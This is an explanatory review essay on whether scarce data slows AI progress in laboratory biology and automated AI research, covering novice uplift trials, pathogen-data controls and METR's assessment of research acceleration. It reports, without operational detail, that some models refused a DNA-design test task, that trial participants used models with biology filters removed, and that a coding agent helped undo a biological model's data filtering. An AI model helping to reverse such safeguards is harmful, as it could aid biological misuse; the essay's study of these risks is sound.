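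But the undocumented task was also harder in other ways. It included most of the requirements of the DNA-design task and added more, and the biologists' average score was a third lower on it. Three of the strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused to attempt it, so nobody knows how well they would have done. The comparison with people also partly measures programming skill, because all three tasks required Python and the biologists made programming errors as well as biological ones.

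Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs, and all three of its runs assembled the DNA correctly. When a program failed to compile, a person passed the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the fault in one attempt. The model succeeded more often this way than in simulation, probably because models given only the simulator didn't always check their work. So part of laboratory biology has a fast, free verifier, even though the experiment itself doesn't.

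Scientists seldom record how they choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on this choice by giving them the records that a real laboratory had when it faced a decision and asking what the laboratory should do next. The 20 tasks came from records that the models were unlikely to have seen. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next step.

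One-sentence hints showed that the models already had the necessary knowledge. So they seem to have lacked judgement about which facts mattered, and published papers contain little of the reasoning that would teach it. However, the marking rewarded agreement with the laboratory's decision, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Reilly and colleagues also made tasks harder when a model solved them too easily, which lowers the scores.

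### What happened when novices went into a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that, unlike these tests, required beginners to carry out experiments. The researchers divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

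Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Apart from safety training, nobody taught them any laboratory methods, and they had to work out for themselves which protocols and materials to use. The tasks modelled the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

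| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that can't replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with models and five people without them completed all three core tasks. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on the core set or on any single task.

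With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence against a modest one.

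The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have completed the first four.

### Was the problem in their hands?

A natural interpretation is that the models supplied the knowledge but the participants lacked the manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this by examining participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

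DNA assembly was the only task on which the group with models did worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which they could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 finished with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

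So about 41% succeeded at the hands-on stage, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Still, 31 of the 60 participants had a plan that would have failed even with perfect technique, and the models had often given them bad advice.

This weakens the case that missing data about manual work limited the models, because planning this sort of assembly is well documented and the models still got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit even if models have learned nothing more about manual work.

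### Why did other novice studies find larger effects?

The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a virology protocol. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a 54% success rate with a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models helped most clearly with growing cells, where they multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

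*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found a large benefit on computer-based work. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

These studies measured documents and answers, which a model can largely produce by itself. A novice who copies out a good protocol scores well without understanding it. In the laboratory, the same novice has to find the right materials, notice when something has gone wrong and get several steps right in a row. The large effects on written tasks are therefore compatible with the small effect in the laboratory.

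The institute also reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at difficult experiments, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the institute doesn't give the success rate for people without a model, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, over half of the participants without a model grew cells. Heavy users may also have been more determined, which would help them with or without AI.

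Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. But their best estimate was that greater use went with higher odds of success, and the range of uncertainty included a substantial benefit, so the two results don't really conflict.

No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September 2026, still uses Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence about laboratory work. For most of that trial, the best OpenAI reasoning model available to participants was o3, which OpenAI rated below High in biology. The trial therefore neither contradicts nor confirms OpenAI's later High ratings.

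### Is tacit knowledge a kind of missing data?

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points out that scientists leave many small decisions and repairs out of their papers when they describe experiments. Their reasons for doing so matter for the data-abundance hypothesis. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish between judgement that experts could explain but usually don't, physical skill that is hard to put into words, and knowledge that depends on several people working together.

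Unwritten judgement is missing data in the ordinary sense, and a developer can pay for it, as OpenAI did with its 52 laboratory procedures. But no amount of training data for a model removes a person's need to practise physical skills, such as holding a pipette, even if the model can describe exactly how to do it.

Researchers disagree about how much this practice slows people down. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. They estimate that learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that governments shouldn't count on inexperience as a safeguard, because people can learn the basic skills quickly.

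Hong and colleagues' results support both sides. The 55% success rate at growing cells with only the internet was much higher than they had expected for a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks in 156 hours of laboratory time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff, likewise argues that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge.

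Some supposedly tacit knowledge is already public as video. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them, while a chatbot mostly describes these things. So a count of papers would underestimate what a novice, and perhaps a future model, can learn from the internet.

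Scientists also choose which images to publish, and a paper usually shows the clearest result rather than the ambiguous ones. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. A million clean images might teach a model less about a confusing result than a few thousand ordinary ones, so the number of images alone is a poor measure of useful data.

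A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work than with other tasks, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. These scientists already have the manual skills, so inexperience can't be the only reason AI helps less in the lab, and experiments also take time no matter who plans them.

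### Plenty of sequences, few measured effects

Biological AI models face a different shortage, of experimental measurements. A model can learn from natural sequences which changes a protein usually tolerates, but much less about properties that natural selection did not favour. To get data on those properties, researchers have to make altered proteins and measure what they do. This may be why general models such as Astra did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations, even though they were trained on most published biology.

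Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models and concluded that data availability and quality seem to limit progress more than computation does. Of the 1,009 models with known training datasets, 159 used the Protein Data Bank and 93 used UniProt. About a fifth of all the models adapted an existing one, most often ESM-2. The largest biological training runs used around a hundred times less computation than the leading language models. However, universities built most of the catalogued models and may use little computation only because they can't afford more.

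Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The experiments behind the Protein Data Bank cost about $12 billion, at least 12,000 times as much.

The comparison shows how expensive it would be to create a similar archive for another problem. It doesn't show that a shortage of data delayed AlphaFold 2, because the archive was already public and had probably been good enough for years.

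Not every new design requires measurements of function. Researchers have used models trained on genomes to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* reports that some of these differed from anything known in nature by up to 7% and worked better than the best natural ones. Natural genomes already contained a lot of information about what makes a bacteriophage work, and researchers could test the designs in the laboratory. A design with no close natural relatives, or one that takes months to test, would be much harder.

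### What can coding agents add?

Specialised biological models used to require a user who understood both biology and software. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps, may reduce this requirement. Righetti and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, argue that such agents could run existing biological models, modify them or help build new ones.

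Agents are better at choosing these tools than at using them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models. Many scored around 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic design problem. They could operate two real tools, but most did so inconsistently. Their failures often came from mishandling data or working unsupervised, and giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. So they were often limited by their software skills rather than their knowledge of biology.

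To test whether agents could modify a biological model, Righetti and colleagues had an AI engineer with no biology background use a coding agent to reverse some of the effects of data filtering. The work took a weekend. The modified model became better at predicting the type of sequence its developers had filtered out, but the improvement was not statistically significant on sequences kept back for testing. Righetti and colleagues consider the current risk from the modified model low because better public models already exist. The engineer knew a lot about AI, so the test doesn't show what a complete beginner could do.

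Building a new tool doesn't necessarily take a large team either. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a tool from limited published information. If they can, keeping a dangerous tool private offers less protection.

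Coding agents therefore give biology some of the benefit of software's plentiful data and automatic checks. A forecaster who counted only biological data would miss this. But better software can't reveal the effect of a mutation that nobody has measured. Agents might make existing measurements more useful by collecting results scattered across papers' appendices into one dataset. After that, as coding gets easier, making new measurements would account for more of the remaining difficulty.

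### Should governments restrict new pathogen data?

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling a narrow class of such measurements before AI developers can obtain them. The proposed system has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how changes to potential pandemic viruses make them more dangerous.

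Controls become stricter at each level, from logging access to checking users' identities and approving each project. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only results that had passed a safety check. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. The rules would cover newly created data, not data already public.

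The general idea has considerable support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat certain biological data the way sensitive health records are treated. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement as support for data controls in general, though not necessarily for these five levels. Biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif describes growing support for managed access to high-risk data.

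The proposal depends on a version of the data-abundance hypothesis in which models need closely related data to acquire a dangerous capability. Experiments in which researchers removed viral data give this some support. But those experiments mainly removed sequences, many of which would stay public under the proposal. The strictest controls would apply to measured effects, and there is much less direct evidence that models need that data.

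Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that several models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and say that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data. Righetti and colleagues also think that data may be a strong bottleneck but that real uncertainty remains. An experiment that added or removed measured effects while leaving the sequences unchanged would be more informative than further experiments with sequences.

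Restrictions would also reduce the benefits of openness. Scientists share data so that others can check results, build on them and avoid repeating work. Measurements of how a virus escapes immunity, for example, can also help people design vaccines. Existing controls on human genetic data don't inspire much confidence, because committees can take months to consider requests and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary.

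Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit these drawbacks with deadlines, a right of appeal and an exemption for diseases causing a major outbreak. They also suggest that controlling the most dangerous data could make it safer to release models openly. But secure systems with enough computing power to train AI would be expensive, and the plan would work poorly unless other countries adopted similar rules.

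Another objection is that automated laboratories could weaken restrictions on access to measurements, which work best when the measurements are expensive to reproduce. If AI-run laboratories make experiments cheap, someone who can't obtain a restricted dataset might generate a substitute. These laboratories would also act as verifiers.

An early example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the lab, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, so they didn't produce the kind of functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues most want to protect.

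## Will autonomous AI research wait for data that nobody recorded?

Like biologists, AI researchers seldom publish their failed attempts or the reasons for their choices. But nearly all their experiments run on computers, so the missing records should be easier to create. AI research was also the last of OpenAI's three fields to reach High, despite plentiful public code, and a lack of work records is one possible explanation. How much that lack matters probably depends on the part of the job:

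| Step | Public data | What seldom gets published | Time needed to check success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Hundreds of billions of tokens of code | Discarded versions | Seconds or minutes, if tests exist |
| Running and debugging experiments | Released code, bug reports, a few training logs | Most failed runs and their repairs | Minutes for a crash, days for a bug that only makes the result worse |
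| Choosing what to try | Papers, mostly about ideas that worked | Rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them | Days to months |
| Judging what a result means | Papers' discussions, some peer reviews | Conclusions that the researchers drew and then dropped | Weeks to years |

The times are rough estimates. As an example of what the third column leaves out, suppose a team tries twenty changes to a training method and one works. The paper will describe that change in detail, and the published code will contain the final version. A model trained on both can learn about the successful change, but not how much evidence the team wanted before it gave up on the other nineteen.

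Peer reviews help a little with the last step, because some conferences publish reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. But reviewers often disagree, so a model trained on their reviews would learn a lot of noise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

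### Research with a numerical score

METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, contains seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster, and scores the results automatically. The best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of 20 AI papers by writing all the code itself. On three of those papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. The model was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

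Those scores are now old, and models can work unaided for far longer than they could then. Favaro and Clark (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, report results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later. Favaro and Clark also report that Anthropic's Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They work for Anthropic, but even Kirgis and colleagues, who doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, cite agents that have beaten human experts at improving the training of small language models.

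In another Anthropic study, Claude devised and tested its own ways of correcting undesirable behaviour in other models, and got better results than experienced researchers, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*. According to a digest of press coverage, SnipVote's *Anthropic’s AI improves 10 alignment benchmarks in 6 hours for $4/hr* (2026), scores improved on all ten target benchmarks without a loss of general performance, and Claude's best methods overtook the researchers' proposals within six hours. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

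This is evidence that a model can find good methods without records of how people found theirs. But Claude relied mostly on benchmarks to judge its ideas. It could try many and keep whichever scored best, and if a benchmark had measured the wrong thing, Claude would have improved the wrong thing with very little effort. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that someone can specify precisely and grade automatically. High scores are therefore much stronger evidence about the first two steps in the table than about the last two.

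### Research without one

Kirgis and colleagues tested those last two steps more directly, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, additional credit for renting processors, and full use of the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

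The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The best mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. They then dismissed these directions after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, so the agents had the relevant criticism but didn't use it well.

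Missing records could explain part of this. The agents were good at proposing ideas, which papers are full of, but papers rarely explain how a researcher decided a test was too weak to rule an idea out. However, the agents also ignored limits on paper length and misjudged how much time they had. A program can check both, so reinforcement learning might correct those faults without human records.

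Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. But developers have since released stronger models. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that some of the researchers are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. The researchers also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early view.

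### Can laboratories make their own records?

An AI company can collect its own research data instead of relying on what other researchers publish. It can store every code change, experiment and discussion, along with its agents' transcripts, which include failed attempts. Suppose a company runs 1,000 small experiments a day and 5% of them succeed. After a year it has about 18,000 successes and 347,000 failures, each with the reasoning that led to it.

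Anthropic evidently keeps some records of this sort. In autumn 2026 it let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and analyses of AI's effect on the pace of work. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers, which suggests that it considers its private knowledge valuable. This doesn't show that Anthropic trains models on these records, or that doing so improves the models' judgement.

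AI will make more and more of the decisions in such records. According to *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building* (Waldvogel, 2026), Claude was leading about 26% of the company's research and development tasks by September, up from none in February, while people supervised and set the overall direction. A transcript of a poor decision is useful for training only if a person or a later result shows that the decision was poor. The records are therefore most useful for training where experiments already produce a clear score.

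### How much is AI speeding up research already?

METR's investigators spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

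The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because the public estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores, it can't show that Anthropic's models are improving equally fast at work without clear answers.

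Still, if the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into two sources, more training computation and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computation still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, a threefold speed-up. If methods had originally contributed twice as much as computation, they would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

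Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to

√(research labour × experimental computation)

If computation stays fixed, research labour must increase four to nine times for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the required increase today is about tenfold, which would mean each researcher doing ten days of work in one day.

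Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but this is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

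METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has now passed the next threshold too. This threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

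None of this requires AI to have good research judgement. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a forum essay, argues that research contains a lot of "dark matter" that fits no neat category of task, and that taste is hard to automate. But a person can supply the taste while AI shortens the wait between having an idea and seeing the result. Missing records might therefore delay autonomous research much longer than they delay human research sped up by AI.

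### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects AI to do research without people soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think AI will likely reach this point in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of doing so before 2029.

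The biggest single reason for the change was METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. The forecasters then tried several ways of projecting the trend:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
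|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point of a general ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
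| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data and all of them extend recent trends. A shortage of data about judgement would affect these forecasts only if it had already slowed progress. If coding has advanced quickly and judgement becomes the main obstacle later, the forecasts will miss the slowdown.

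The first method also makes a strong assumption about judgement. Its median case assumes that AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That estimate is based on the speed of progress, and nobody had measured taste directly. Opus 4.8, by contrast, dropped its best ideas after flimsy tests. Newer models may be much better, but if most of the acceleration comes from faster coding, a forecast that attributes it to taste probably gives too early a date.

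### Why judgement might remain slow

The disagreement predates METR's figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed two opposing views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers took it as evidence that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take automated research seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence for a gap but less that it is growing, because a single round of shadow evaluations can't show whether AI has been improving at open-ended work, or how fast.

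Their argument relies partly on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Making half of the work 100 times faster barely doubles the overall speed. Making 90% of it 100 times faster gives a factor of about nine, and 99% gives about 50. So if choosing directions and interpreting results are a tenth of AI research and AI can't speed them up, overall progress can't become more than ten times faster. That would still be an enormous change.

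Feedback on research judgement is also expensive and slow. Suppose a large training run costs $10 million and takes a month. A thousand runs would cost $10 billion, and a thousand attempts is a small number for reinforcement learning. Small experiments are far cheaper, and Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to train Chinchilla partly by training hundreds of smaller models. But some improvements found in small models disappear in larger ones, and knowing which will last is a large part of research judgement. Human researchers presumably learn this from far fewer than a thousand large runs, so AI might not need that many either.

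METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR considered whether slow experiments or poor judgement could limit progress.

### What would settle the dispute?

Both sides accept that AI is improving quickly on research with a numerical score, but they disagree about how far that alone can advance the field. AI as Normal Technology expects AI to make existing systems faster and more efficient, since a program can score those improvements, but doesn't expect this to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. In Cotra's account, better methods multiply the effect of computation, and developers can measure many of those gains automatically. If most progress comes from such improvements, judgement on open-ended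 questions may matter less than shadow evaluations suggest.

Another disagreement is whether practice on scored tasks also improves judgement on unscored ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models, which would help answer this. If models trained mainly on scored tasks started producing papers that the original authors accepted, missing records would look like a minor obstacle. A laboratory could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with the laboratory's own private research records and one with the same amount of ordinary code, then giving both the same unpublished questions.

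In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues measured how well language models can pick better research directions. They gave models pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 such pairs and gave a tool for finding related papers was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, which the team also gave to human experts, this system was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%.

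The model needed data to develop this kind of judgement, but a few thousand published outcomes improved it greatly, without any record of the researchers' reasoning. A laboratory that runs thousands of small experiments could produce similar data itself. Unlike in real research, people had already thought both ideas worth publishing, which made the test easier. The test also doesn't show whether a model can tell when to abandon its own idea, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. To test that, researchers could train a model on experimental scores alone, give it a fixed budget and a set of unfinished projects, and compare the ones it continues with the ones experienced researchers would continue.

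## How should a forecaster use data abundance?

A forecaster could measure the general ability of AI models instead of counting data, and assume that every field improves as that ability rises. This assumption would explain why the three dangerous fields reached OpenAI's High level so close together.

### How do many test scores become one number?

The best-known measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, so a simple average would have depended on which tests each model happened to take. They assumed instead that

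score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

A program then finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. The fitted capability was 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would score 88% and GPT-4o 33%. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the zero point of the scale at the difficulty of one old benchmark.

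The resulting number also predicts results other than the scores that went into it. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models. Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking, so the index isn't a fully independent predictor of hacking ability.

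### How much is left for causes specific to a field?

Researchers usually answer this with principal component analysis or factor analysis. Both find a weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such combination captured about half the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75%. The last two used the same public leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

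*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component's share of the variation in scores peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so the fall is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised. The scores of four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

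Part of the general factor may reflect when models were released, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, the first factor explained 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. The true fall could plausibly be anything from zero to over 30 percentage points.

Benchmark scores correlate only slightly more within a category, such as mathematics or coding, than across categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

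These results seem to leave between a fifth and a half of the variation for everything else, including data, noise, test formats and developers' priorities. But they don't limit how much data could affect the *order* of fields. Before the analysis, Zhu and Krakauer both rescaled every benchmark to have an average of zero, which removes any difference in average scores between fields. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% in one field, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% in a second. A single factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model scores 40 points higher in the first field, possibly because that field has more data.

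So the two explanations are compatible. Rising general ability could determine when all fields improve, while data help determine how far apart they are. In Epoch AI's formula, a field's advantage would appear as a lower difficulty, *D*. But *D* also depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions, so a forecaster can't infer the effect of data from it. Companies' danger thresholds have the same problem, since some are harder to reach than others.

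Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately, but they improve all of them because customers want them all. General ability in the contingent world partly measures how much training data developers are buying for every field. A count of public data would miss those purchases, even though data would still be causing the scores to rise.

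The second-largest component slightly supports the contingent view. Models that scored high on it were good at long practical tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's Claude models. This matches what Anthropic is known to work on. But the component was barely larger than expected by chance.

Zhu tested how much a forecaster gains from using more than one number. Zhu predicted a model's scores on benchmarks of professional work, one at a time, from its scores on eleven others. A simple average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. That small gain disappeared with some prediction methods.

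### Can a profile of abilities do better?

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They chose this over extracting factors from a group of models because those factors change when new models join the group. One scale measures how unlikely it is that a similar question has appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, which is close to a measure of data abundance for a single question. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

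GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, generally from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict which questions that model would get right.

When comparing a question that the model got right with one that it got wrong, the program had predicted a higher chance of success on the former 84% of the time for familiar kinds of question, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that an ability profile carries over to unfamiliar questions, although accuracy falls.

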